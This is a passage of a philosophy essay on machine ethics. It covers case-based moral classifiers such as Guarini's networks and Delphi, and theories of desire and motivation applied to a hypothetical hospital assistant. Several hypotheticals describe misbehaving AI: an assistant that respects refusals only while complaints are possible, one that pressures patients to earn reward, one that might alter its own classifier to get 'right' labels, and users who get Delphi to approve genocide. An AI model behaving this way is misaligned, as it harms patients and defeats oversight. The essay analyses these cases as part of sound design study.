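|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1, *r* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| *p* = 2, *r* = 1 | 0.64 | 0.58 | impermissible |
| *p* = 1, *r* = 2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | permissible |

If a designer doubles the weight of respect for refusals because they think it is especially important, the assistant becomes *more* willing to mention the worried daughter, because 0.5 on the respect scale is closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. For a response at (0.4, 0.3), which also ties when the weights are equal, doubling the weight of respect instead makes the response impermissible. The weights therefore don't simply express how much each consideration matters morally.

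Leaving the weights equal is not a neutral choice either. If the designer measured pressure from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, every squared difference in pressure would be a hundred times as large.

One way to justify a weighting is to fit it to people's verdicts. If the nurses say the new response is wrong, *p* must be greater than *r*, but it could be slightly greater or a thousand times greater. More cases would narrow the range. But even a perfect fit would only show, as with MedEthEx, that the assistant agrees with the people who gave the verdicts.

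Another way is to set the scale from the statistics of the cases. Guarini, who has trained networks on moral cases, uses Mahalanobis distance. If the features vary independently, this measure divides each difference by how widely that feature varies within the cluster. For example, if acceptable responses differ a lot in pressure but hardly at all in respect, a small shortfall in respect counts heavily. The method is statistically sensible, but the spread depends on which cases someone collected, and a ward that had recorded few firm but acceptable responses would get different verdicts. Guarini offers the measure only as a useful choice for now, and knows of no research on which measure people use when they compare moral cases.

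The staff could also give reasons. A nurse might say that mentioning the daughter is worse than it looks because the patient is frightened of losing her. Most people would want this sort of justification for a moral verdict, but to give it the nurse has to put a consideration into words.

### Clark's objection and Churchland's concession

Andy Clark thinks accounts like Churchland's leave out this use of language. In *Word and Action* (2000), he argues that neither rules nor know-how alone can explain moral thought, which depends on how linguistic tools interact with more basic biological forms of thinking.

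Clark's objection is strongest when people have to solve a moral problem together, a situation he had already discussed in a 1996 essay. Suppose the patient's daughter thinks he is confused and the nurse thinks he knows his own mind. The nurse has learned from hundreds of patients, but she cannot copy the connections in her brain into the daughter's. She can say, "He isn't confused, he's lost his hearing aid," and the daughter may see his odd answers differently at once. They can also agree to ask him once more in the morning and then stop. That instruction leaves out nearly everything the nurse knows, but the night staff can follow it without sharing her experience.

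Churchland accepted much of this in *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), his reply to Clark. He agrees that moral thought involves both the brain's nondiscursive mechanisms and an often highly discursive "scaffolding" in the social world, and that an account "that focuses only on brain mechanisms will be missing something vital". He also grants that the interplay between the two improves the quality of people's nondiscursive thinking as well as extending its reach, which is a large concession. His 2015 paper makes little use of it, and he again credits the connections between brain cells with "the real work" and gives stated rules hardly any role.

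To work on moral problems with the staff, a hospital assistant would need the interplay Clark describes. A network that only sorted responses into permissible and impermissible could not do this work. Adding a program to put its verdicts into fluent English would not be enough, because the nurse's remark about the hearing aid also has to change how the network classifies the case.

### Particularism and the need for a pattern

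Moral particularists such as Dancy deny that moral judgement rests on general principles, so they have an interest in networks that learn from cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls Aristotle the view's forefather because he held that judgement in particular cases depends on perception. Suppose a woman kills an attacker to save her own life. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, someone who believes in principles can replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A particularist can agree that she did nothing wrong, but will say this is because of the features of her case and not because of the revised principle.

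Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that particularism makes it hard to understand how anyone learns right from wrong. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and then apply the words to new cases.
2. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common except being right.
3. So right acts must follow some pattern in their other features, and the learner picks it up.
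4. A pattern of this kind is what moral principles describe.

Dancy answered that neural networks might show how someone could learn the difference without principles. But he can't use networks to deny that there is a pattern, because any trained network computes some function of its inputs, and one that reliably gets new cases right must have picked up something that the cases share. In the ward example with double weight on pressure, a response with pressure *x* and respect *y* is impermissible whenever 2(*x* − 0.55) > *y* − 0.45. The assistant's verdicts conform to this formula even if it doesn't store the formula.

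The argument is weakest where it moves from a pattern to a principle. Guarini calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short enough for someone to use as a premise in practical reasoning. The formula above is surveyable, but a pattern that takes thousands of connection strengths to specify is not. Summarising such a pattern as "acts in the impermissible region are impermissible" would not help, because the summary is empty. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example of "murder is always wrong", which is just as empty if "murder" means wrongful killing. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith can insist that there is a pattern, and Dancy can still deny that anyone could write it down and reason from it.

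### Guarini's networks

Guarini built networks partly to test Dancy's suggestion. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), he explains that he was more interested in how people reason about ethics than in any practical use. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early network that Guarini trained on 22 simple cases and then ran on 38 more. In two of the training cases, Jack kills Jill. This counts as permissible when innocent lives are saved, but not when Jack makes a lot of money.

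Wallach says the network was relatively good at classifying the cases but gives no percentage. The network was sensitive to its training cases and could become biased against men or women unless Jack and Jill performed exactly matching acts in them. It also could not state a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts, an ability that Guarini considers essential for more developed moral machines.

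A later version, the Moral Case Classifier, reads a case one phrase at a time. The phrases name a person, an act (killing or allowing to die), and a motive or consequence. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, and Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones. Another 24 units copy the hidden units' previous activity, so the network still has a trace of "Jill" and "kills" when it reaches the consequence. Training went much better when Guarini gave the network the right verdict on each part of a case as it came in, and some versions could not learn otherwise.

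Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Some resembled Thomson's violinist, in that one person allowed another to die to escape an imposed burden. Guarini trained the network to classify this as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The network was trained on only four cases of each kind, but gave the intended verdict on all 33 test cases of each.

As the network learned the verdicts, it arranged the cases in a space of 24 dimensions, one for each hidden unit, although its training data did not specify which cases were alike. It classified a case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, even though the case's point in this space was closer, by Mahalanobis distance, to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

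Guarini explains this with *contributory standards*, which specify only whether a feature counts for or against an act. When he tested killing without any motive or consequence, the network classified it as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless blank and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He infers that killing counts against an act and escape counts in its favour throughout the network. He also infers that escape outweighs killing in the hidden layer, while killing outweighs escape at the output. He argues that this would be hard to explain if killing to escape a burden made an indivisible contribution.

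The surprise may come partly from Guarini's choice of measure, because no part of the network calculates Mahalanobis distance. The output unit applies its own weights to the hidden units and classifies the act as impermissible. By the definition of representation used so far, the network does not represent this killing as similar to the permissible cases unless some further process uses that similarity, which Guarini suggests is possible.

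*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper by Guarini, questions whether Dancy's particularism can explain why people find some cases more alike than others. Guarini later illustrated the problem with a man stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping many people behind him. In one version they can get out only by killing him, in another they need only wound him badly, and in a third they need only ask him to try harder. Even someone who would permit all three is likely to find killing him more like wounding him than like asking him to try harder. This makes sense if killing still counts against the act when the lives saved outweigh it, but it is puzzling if saving lives cancels the objection to killing altogether.

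But Dancy can accept this verdict. In his more moderate statements, he allows features to have a default direction that other features can reverse, and he can say that killing keeps its default direction in the cave. The network doesn't refute him either, because its trainer chose the cases and the verdicts, and a network with hidden units can also learn that a feature counts for an act in one setting and against it in another. The experiment shows that a network can learn verdicts that fit contributory standards, but it doesn't show whether correct moral verdicts fit them.

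People also change their minds about cases, which was harder for Guarini's networks. One common method is to compare contrast cases. Someone who permits unplugging the violinist but forbids a certain abortion can look for a difference between the cases, such as that between letting die and killing, and ask whether it justifies opposite verdicts. If she decides it doesn't, she has to revise one of the verdicts. This requires her to isolate a feature, treat it as a reason and apply the result to both cases. Guarini's classifier could change its verdict only if someone retrained it with a different answer.

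He proposes that a separate process could read the hidden units and make the standards explicit. This process might get the standards wrong, and a mismatch between a stated standard and an automatic verdict could prompt the system to reconsider either one. Explicit reasoning could then change which cases the system treats as alike, much as Clark says language does for people.

### Delphi and later classifiers

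In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements so that it could respond to situations described in ordinary English. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. Guarini's classifier, which covered only two acts and fourteen motives and consequences, could not take these sentences as input.

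Users soon found that they could get Delphi to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. The phrase resembles one that often makes an act acceptable, and Delphi apparently gave it far too much weight. Its makers later described it as predicting the judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledged its biases and its limited awareness of other cultures. Delphi also gave no arguments for its verdicts, so a user who disagreed had no reasoning to examine.

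A classifier can score highly on moral judgments without being consistent. Classifiers trained on *Moral Stories*, a collection of short narratives, reached 99.8% accuracy on the original material. Changing as few as three to five words in a situation, so that the correct verdict also changed, could cut accuracy to 51%, about chance level for two equally common verdicts. Wording that merely hinted at a verdict lowered accuracy to 77%.

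By contrast, pairing the situations with a misleading social norm lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. This robustness is desirable, but it also suggests that the classifiers made little use of the norm. An explanation that cited the norm as the reason for a classifier's verdict would therefore probably have been misleading.

Today's language models can do what Delphi did and will also justify their verdicts on request. Contrast cases can help check those justifications. Researchers have used GPT-4 to fill in story templates that vary whether someone causes a harm or fails to prevent it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. A hospital could do the same with stories about patients' refusals. If the assistant says it may press a patient because he is frightened, the hospital could retell the story without his fear and change nothing else. If the assistant still recommends pressing him,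 his fear did not explain its verdict.

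## Desires, goals and values in artificial agents

A system can contain a classifier that correctly labels every way of pressuring a patient as wrong and may still pressure the patient, because a label does not motivate action. If moral judgements are conative states, or if a moral agent needs such states as well as beliefs, a designer has to know what would make a machine's internal state a desire. Philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any state that motivates (PhilPapers, *desire and motivation*), but they disagree about what such a state must be like.

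### Three accounts of desire

Michael Smith defines a desire by its dispositions. Roughly, a desire that a patient recover is a state that persists when the person who has it notices that the patient has not recovered, and that disposes that person to bring about the recovery. A belief that the patient has recovered tends to disappear in the same circumstances. Smith intended his account to cover desires that a person has but is not currently feeling. For example, a father may spend decades wanting his children to do well but feel the desire only now and then.

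A machine without feelings could therefore have desires on Smith's account, but the account may attribute desires to too many things. A thermostat's setting would seem to count as a desire, because it persists while the room is cold and disposes the thermostat to turn on the heating. Smith's defenders can reply that a desire requires a richer set of dispositions. A nurse who wants a patient to recover brings him his tablets, calls the doctor if they don't work, and stops bringing them if they make him worse, whereas a thermostat has only one response. This reply seems right, but it makes desire a matter of degree, and some simple programs will be borderline cases.

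Warren Quinn raised a different objection. He imagined a man disposed to turn on every silent radio he comes across, for no purpose, not even to hear music or news. The man sees nothing good in turning on the radios, and Quinn denied that the disposition alone gives him any reason to do it. An assistant that sends reminders whenever a tablet is overdue might be no different from this man.

Pleasure-based accounts tie desire to feeling. On one version, to desire something is to take pleasure in imagining it. Galen Strawson supported this link with his "Weather Watchers", imaginary creatures who are rooted to the ground and cannot act, but who hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains. If these creatures have desires, then desire does not require a disposition to act. On these accounts, a machine without feelings would have no desires, even if it persistently pursued a patient's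 recovery.

These views may be about different things that are both called "desire". Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that affective desires, which involve pleasure or displeasure, are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers conflate the two. If so, an assistant could have goals but no affective desires. Its goals would be enough to make it act, but they may not be enough for moral judgement if that depends on emotion.

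Timothy Schroeder explains desire in terms of learning. On his account, to want the patient to recover is to represent his recovery in a way that makes it a *reward*, meaning that the representation helps produce a signal that drives a certain kind of learning. Motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire in people, not desire itself. The human reward system computes both the reward received now and the reward expected next. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly identify desires with states involved in computing the received reward. Chronic addiction affects the computation of expected reward, so the system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than it brings. They see this as a distorted prediction rather than simply a very strong desire.

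A machine without feelings could have desires on Schroeder's account if it had the right kind of learning. But if engineers permanently switched off an assistant's learning before installing it on a hospital ward, the account would imply that the assistant had lost all its desires. This is odd, because the assistant would behave the same just after the change as just before it.

Patrick Butlin raises another objection in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), arguing that his own account distinguishes desires from basic drives more sharply than Schroeder's does. He cites experiments on incentive learning. In such experiments, rats that learned to press a lever for a new food while full don't press it more when hungry until they have eaten that food while hungry. So a drive can be present before the animal has learned to want what would satisfy it. Similarly, a robot's low-battery signal would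 be more like a drive than a desire to reach the charger.

Some philosophers think that desires are a kind of belief. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* argues that to desire something is to believe that there is a reason to bring it about, and that this view is compatible with the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. If so, a machine that could represent reasons might need no further kind of state to have desires. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, complain that philosophers of mind have neglected desire and come to accept several dogmas about it, so designers should be wary of treating any one account as established.

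### A decision by Robin Hood

Belief–desire–intention programs have separate stores for beliefs (information about the surroundings), desires (goals) and intentions (chosen actions). *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) adds moral values, moral rules and ethical principles to this design. The paper demonstrates the extended design with a program about Robin Hood, who can give to people, steal from them, tax them, court them or wait.

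The program begins with Robin's beliefs, such as that Paul is poor and Prince John is rich. It also contains his two desires, to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. It uses these to work out which actions are possible (the poor cannot give) and which he desires. Other lines classify giving as generous, and stealing and taxing as ungenerous. A moral rule makes it moral for Robin to be generous to the poor.

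Finally, the program applies six ethical principles in order of preference. The highest-ranked principle accepts only actions that are possible, desired and moral, and none of the eleven possible actions qualifies. Four of them come out as follows:

| Action | Desired? | Moral? | Highest-ranked principle that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | second |
| Court Marian | yes | no rule applies | third |
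| Steal from Prince John | yes | no rule applies | third |
| Wait | no | no rule applies | fifth |

No other action satisfies the second principle, so Robin gives to Paul.

Robin makes this gift without any stored desire to give Paul anything. According to one version of the *Humean theory of motivation*, no one can intentionally do something without first having a desire to do it. A Humean who wants to treat Robin's gift as an intentional action must therefore find the desire elsewhere in the program. The obvious place is the moral rule together with the ranking of principles, since these led to the gift. If a programmer swapped the second and third principles, Robin would court Marian or steal from someone rich, although his listed beliefs, desires and moral rules would be exactly the same. So a part of the program that isn't labelled a desire does much of what desires are supposed to do.

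The line that says Robin desires to court Marian plays part of the role a desire should. If we deleted the rule about generosity, nothing would count as moral and courting her would become one of his best options. But the demonstration takes a fixed list of facts and returns a verdict. It omits the part of the design that would update Robin's beliefs, and he never tries again after a failure. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that desires in their model have no degrees, so Robin cannot want one thing more than another. By Smith's test, his desire to court Marian is at best a very thin one.

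A program of the same type running continuously on a ward could come much closer to having a desire. It might keep the goal "the patient has taken the antibiotic" after the patient refuses, find another way to achieve it, such as asking the doctor about a syrup, and drop the goal once he has taken the drug. This would be a desire on Smith's account. Schroeder's account would also require the goal to drive learning, and a pleasure-based account would require the system to be able to feel.

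Cointe and colleagues separate moral values from desires so that an agent can distinguish its desires from its moral motivations and explain how it reconciled them. This would also be useful in a hospital, where staff could check the assistant's record and see that it had ranked respect for a refusal above the goal of getting the tablets taken. The team has also adapted the design for financial agents that trade assets according to their stakeholders' values.

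"Value" is as ambiguous a term as "desire". In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) review the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who groups human values by the motivational goals they express. Robin's generosity, by contrast, is a classification of certain acts in certain situations and expresses no goal. It affects what he does only because a rule and a principle use it.

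The design can also judge other agents, and its judgments depend on what it represents about their minds. When Little John gives to Peter, Robin judges him unethical because, as far as Robin knows, Peter isn't poor. If the program instead uses Little John's beliefs, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judges him ethical. Similarly, an assistant could distinguish a nurse who pressed a patient because she misread his notes from one who knew he had understood and refused.

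### Reward, value and policy

People usually write the goals into a belief–desire–intention program. A *reinforcement learner* instead learns what to do from the results of its own actions. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas gives the example of a baby plover that has to learn to survive by hopping around. An artificial learner receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. It searches for a *policy*, a way of choosing an action in each state, that brings as much reward as possible over time.

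Many learners do this by storing a value, Q(s, a), for taking action *a* in state *s*. The value estimates how much reward will follow, including later reward, and the learner revises it after each step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the *temporal difference error*, the gap between the learner's previous estimate and one based on the reward and the new state.

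Suppose that the hospital assistant asks the patient why he is refusing, an action with a stored value of 2. He explains, and the assistant receives a reward of 1. The best action in its new situation has a value of 3. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the update is

error = 1 + (0.9 × 3) − 2 = 1.7

new value = 2 + (0.5 × 1.7) = 2.85

The new value can then raise the value of earlier actions that lead to asking, so the assistant can learn to do something that brings no reward itself. Suppose the assistant had waited for the visitors to leave before asking, and that asking is the best action once they have gone. Suppose also that waiting had a stored value of 1 and brought no reward. The next time the assistant waits, the value of waiting becomes 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2.85 − 1), or about 1.78. With the old value of 2 for asking, it would have risen only to 1.4.

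Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that the way a system learns can give it goals. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which a system acts if it has learned to produce an output because an internal state carries information about its surroundings. The problem is that AlexNet, an image classifier, meets this condition. During training it receives the right label for each picture, and its internal patterns for pandas come to produce the answer "panda". But its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give one answer to reach a better position later. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

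Butlin's account depends on how a system acquired its dispositions. Suppose engineers trained a second assistant to copy everything the first one does by giving it the correct response to each situation. By Butlin's standard, only the first would have goals. The first would also keep its goals if its engineers switched off its learning, because its actions would still result from the right kind of history. Smith's test is based on present dispositions, so it gives the same result for the original and the copy. It seems the better test for a hospital that wants to know what an assistant will do next, while Butlin's helps to explain why the assistant does it. Butlin also says that his account is not meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so a goal in his sense may not amount to a desire.

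The reward signal is usually a poor candidate for the learner's desire. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in one common kind of training the reward changes a network's connections only after the network has processed its input. The reward therefore doesn't affect how the network processed that input. If a nurse supplies the reward by pressing a button when the patient improves, the assistant doesn't have to represent his improvement. On Schroeder's account, though, the assistant's own representation of the improvement would have to produce the reward. Engineers could build such a system. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, raises a further puzzle about what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people.

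The policy controls behaviour, but by itself it resembles a habit. Butlin contrasts evaluative states with turning left at a junction because of past conditioning. You can turn without regarding anything as good. Likewise, a policy that sends a reminder after a missed dose may have no state that represents the patient's recovery as something to achieve.

The learned value is a better candidate than either, because the agent uses it to compare possible actions and choose between them. But it combines everything that may follow from an action into one number. Suppose asking the patient for his reasons has a high value mainly because he then tends to take the antibiotic, and a test shows he is allergic to it. If the assistant's states don't include allergies, the value stays at 2.85 until bad results lower it. A nurse who wanted him to recover would change her plan as soon as she saw the test.

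Some reinforcement learners can do the same. A *model-based* learner stores the likely results of each action separately from the reward it expects in each resulting state. It searches ahead through possible sequences before it acts. If someone corrects its entry for "patient with an allergy takes the antibiotic", its plans can change before it has harmed anyone. The stored predictions work much like beliefs, and the evaluations of outcomes much like desires. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that ordinary reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those able to search ahead with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

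So Smith's account favours the evaluations of outcomes in a model-based learner over the reward, the policy or a simple learned value. A pleasure-based account requires more. Butlin's slides list functional conditions for a state that feels good or bad. The state must pick out something present or imagined and motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, and perhaps it must feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly. He thinks a candidate is the network that evaluates future board positions in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The action values in a simpler game-playing system seem to him more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the process. But the state must also be conscious, and meeting the functional conditions does not show that it is.

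None of this makes the goals good. If the designers reward the assistant for every tablet a patient swallows, its evaluations will favour swallowed tablets, and it will learn to pressure any patient who gives in.

### States that describe and direct

The value of 2.85 has features of both a belief and a desire. The program revises it to match the rewards that follow, as people revise beliefs to fit the evidence, and uses it to choose what to do, which is the role of a desire. In *Directive Content* (2020), Butlin asks what determines whether a state like this instructs a system to act or only describes the action as having a certain value.

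Ruth Millikan argued that many simple representations both describe a situation and direct action. She called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, indicates where the food is and directs her chicks to come and eat. Millikan thought that people's grasp of social norms can work this way too. If a senior nurse tells a new one, "We don't press patients who have refused", she describes what happens on the ward and tells the new nurse what to do.

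This would be a simple design for a moral machine, since one state could both describe what people do and direct the machine's behaviour, but it has a risk. On a ward where staff routinely press patients, an assistant whose norms accurately tracked practice would start pressing patients too. To criticise the ward, it must be able to represent what people do without being directed to do it.

Some hybrid theories posit a more ambitious state of this kind, the *besire*, which is both a belief that an act is right and a desire to do it. Critics object that a besire would have to both yield to evidence and resist it. Defenders can answer that the belief and the desire have different contents, so the besire can give way to evidence that the act isn't right and still persist while the agent has not yet done the act.

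Smith also objects that a person can have the belief without the desire. A nurse who becomes severely depressed may still believe that she ought to comfort a patient but no longer have any desire to do so. Smith argues that if one can exist without the other, they are two separate states. A defender of besires can reply that the depressed nurse no longer sees the patient's distress in quite the same way, so her belief has changed too. In the case of people, it is hard to see how to settle this disagreement without already taking a side.

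The two roles are easier to separate in a machine. An engineer could change one line of the assistant's program so that it always picked the action with the lowest value. The number would still be 2.85 and would still change in response to rewards, but it would now make the assistant avoid the action it had favoured. The directive role therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the number. A besire theorist could insist that a number with a new use is a new state, but that would make the two roles inseparable only by definition, and designers would still have to build and check the connection between evaluation and action.

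### Does a moral agent need inner states?

Looking for desires in machines would be unnecessary if moral agency depended only on what a system does. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a "mindless morality" of this kind in 2004. They describe a system at a chosen level of detail and count it as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which its states change. They count it as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or harm. They separate moral agency from responsibility, so we can identify a program as the source of some harm, and repair or delete it, without blaming it.

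Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents, because an action begins with mental states, including an intention to act, and computers have none. She did not think they were morally neutral, however, because the intentions of the people who design and use them shape how they behave. If an artificial assistant badgers a confused patient, Johnson wants attention to remain on the people whose purposes its behaviour expresses.

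Floridi and Sanders's standard is useful for tracing harm but of little use for assessing moral judgement. An assistant that learned only to maximise the number of tablets a patient swallows could have all three features and cause harm. It would then meet the standard even if it did not represent the patient's refusal as a reason to stop.

Johnson is right that this leaves something out, but that doesn't show that computers can't have it. Thomas Powers argued in 2013 that computers could be moral agents because of their own intentional states (states that are about things), provided those states cause what the computers do. He didn't think such states had to be conscious.

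Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with Johnson that moral agents need intentional states and with Powers that artificial systems can have them. A popular view in machine ethics is that a machine needs only outward, functional intentional states, not a further inner kind. Gudmunsen objects that if there were an inner kind, moral agency would plausibly require it, and thinks it better to say that there is only one kind, and that having an intentional state consists in having the right functional state. Gudmunsen supports this with the example of groups. Many hold that a company can intend to close a factory because its organisation works in a way that others can suitably interpret as an intention. By the same standard, many artificial agents would already have intentional states.

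This makes Gudmunsen's disagreement with Floridi and Sanders narrower than it first appears, since both start from what a system does. They disagree about how much of its functioning counts. An assistant that stops after a refusal because it represents the refusal may produce the same output today as one that stops because it has counted to two. But the two would respond differently to new cases, and a description that leaves out those differences would miss what matters for moral judgement.

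Gudmunsen also denies that a moral agent must be conscious, arguing that people competently treat others as moral agents without first finding out whether they are conscious. Critics reply that we do know that other people are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions nobody can check. Gudmunsen therefore restates the argument for non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. This weakens the first reply more than the second. We might be competent at recognising moral agents only because nearly all the cases we meet are human, so we never have to test whether consciousness is essential.

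Gudmunsen doesn't think any existing machine is a moral agent, because a moral agent must be both autonomous and able to respond adequately to moral reasons. Systems that rely on their designers' moral views tend to lack autonomy.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have an argument against autonomous weapons that does not depend on their claim that moral judgement cannot be codified. They suppose for the sake of argument that a machine's decisions are as good as a human soldier's, or better. Their objection is that the machine would still not make them for the right reasons. In outline:

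1. When a decision is as serious as whether to kill someone, it matters morally that whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have a suitable belief and desire, or must take some consideration as a reason.
3. Machines can do neither.
4. So there is something morally wrong with giving such decisions to machines, even if they decide correctly.

They support the first premise with the example of a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would still be disturbed by an army that knowingly sent him to fight.

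The example shows that bad reasons matter. A machine that acts for no reasons at all does not hate anyone, so it isn't clear that our reaction to the racist should apply to it. Purves and co-authors can say that both the racist and the machine fail to treat the victim's life with the seriousness it deserves. That is a fair point about killing, but a weaker one about hospital care. A patient who has refused an antibiotic mainly wants the assistant to stop, and if a simple timer does this more reliably than a distracted nurse, he may reasonably prefer the timer.

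The third premise depends on which theory of desire is correct. If desires require pleasure, machines without feelings have no desires and so cannot act for reasons in the belief–desire sense. On Smith's account, a model-based learner could have a belief about what pressing the patient will lead to and a desire to avoid that result. Taking something as a reason might also require no feeling, only that the system represent it as counting for or against an act and that this representation guide what the system does. So the argument does not show that no machine could ever act for a reason.

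Designers should check why an agent respects a refusal. Suppose one assistant stops pressing patients to take tablets because it evaluates overriding an informed refusal as bad. Another stops because it has learned that patients who feel pressed file complaints, and that complaints reduce its reward. The two may behave identically on an ordinary ward. The hospital could tell them apart by simulating a patient who understands and refuses as before but has no way to complain. The second assistant will probably start pressing him if it can tell that no complaint will follow and it also earns reward when patients swallow their tablets.

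## Moral judgement and the motivation to act on it

An artificial agent can judge an action wrong and still do it if its planner doesn't use the judgement. Suppose two hospitals install assistants that share the same moral classifier. In each hospital, a patient who understands his illness refuses an antibiotic again, and the classifier labels pressing him to take it as wrong. The first assistant's planner scores each option by how well it serves the ward's targets, then subtracts 3 points from any option the classifier labels wrong. Pressing him scores 6 and accepting his refusal scores 4, so the deduction lowers pressing to 3 and the assistant accepts his refusal. The second assistant prints the label, but its planner compares only the original scores of 6 and 4, so it presses him.

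If nothing in the second assistant used the printout, the verdict would not even be a representation, because a representation is a state that the system uses. So suppose the assistant also uses its verdicts to answer nurses' questions about ethics and to infer new verdicts, for example that it would also be wrong to get a colleague to press him, so that its verdicts affect everything it does except how it treats patients.

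An externalist can say that both assistants judge pressing wrong, and that the second simply lacks a desire to avoid wrongdoing. An internalist would say that the second makes no such judgement. The first assistant would press the patient if doing so scored 9, since 9 − 3 is still more than 4. An internalist can still accept that it judges pressing wrong because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, internalists allow other motives to outweigh the moral one.

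### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Michael Smith's argument for internalism starts from what happens when people change their moral views. Suppose a nurse thinks she ought to press frightened patients, and a colleague convinces her that this is wrong. We would expect her to be less inclined to do it on her next shift. Smith thinks externalists cannot explain this properly:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgement, her motivation reliably changes too.
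2. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgement itself.
3. An externalist has to explain it by something that good people want.
4. This can't be a basic concern for particular goods, such as patients' health, because that concern would stay the same when the judgement changed.
5. So it must be a basic desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.
6. Someone moved in this way cares about her patients only because caring for them happens to be right.
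7. But good people care about such things for their own sake, so the externalist has misdescribed them.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in "she wants to do what is right". This can mean that leaving the patient alone is right and that she wants to leave him alone. It can also mean that she wants to do whatever is right, and would want to do something else if that were right instead. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. Smith thinks the good person has the first kind of desire, and he calls having only the second kind "a fetish or moral vice".

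Externalists have attacked the step from line 5 to line 6. David Copp pointed out that a nurse who wants to do what is right can also care directly about her patients. He added that she might have no standing desire to do right, only a disposition to start wanting whatever she judges right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defended something closer to the view that Smith rejects. On her account, a good person does want to be moral, which covers being fair, honest and kind, and this desire helps turn her judgement that she ought to do something into a desire to do it. The nurse need not think "it's the right thing to do" while she comforts someone.

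David Brink appealed to widely shared attitudes. If sympathy is a deep part of human nature, most people will want to do much of what they think morality requires, even though nothing in the judgement guarantees it. This explains why moral motivation is common, but it doesn't explain as well why motivation follows a change of mind. The nurse may sympathise with a frightened patient just as much after her colleague has convinced her, and sympathy was what made her press him in the first place. Copp and Svavarsdóttir's replies deal better with such cases, and they seem enough to block the argument. Because Smith restricts his claim to good people, externalists can also reply that being reliably moved by one's moral judgements is part of what makes a person good.

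### Wanting the right or wanting particular goods

Engineers can build an assistant with either of the motives in Smith's argument. One assistant might have a single basic goal, to do whatever its moral classifier labels right. Another might have several basic goals that don't refer to rightness, such as patients recovering, understanding their treatment and not being frightened by anyone.

If the hospital's ethics committee corrects the classifier, the first assistant changes its behaviour at once. The second may go on as before until someone adjusts its goals, which is the inflexibility Smith describes in line 4. But the first assistant also acts on the classifier's errors. If an update makes the classifier label bullying as right, the first assistant will bully patients, because it has no other goal that would stop it. The second still has the goal of not frightening patients. Mark Twain's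 Huckleberry Finn resembles the second assistant. He believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he cares about Jim and can't do it.

The first design has another weakness. If the assistant's actual goal is for its classifier to output "right", it could achieve that by changing the classifier. To prevent this, the designer has to ensure that the assistant's goal concerns the acts themselves rather than the label.

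Svavarsdóttir's account suggests a mixed design. When the assistant judges that it ought to leave this patient alone, it creates a goal of leaving him alone, which it pursues directly. It also keeps its other concerns, so a goal created by a single faulty verdict has to compete with them. This design is probably safer, but it makes correction slower, because the goals that earlier verdicts created remain when the classifier changes. The system would need a record of which verdict produced which goal.

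### McDowell on moral perception

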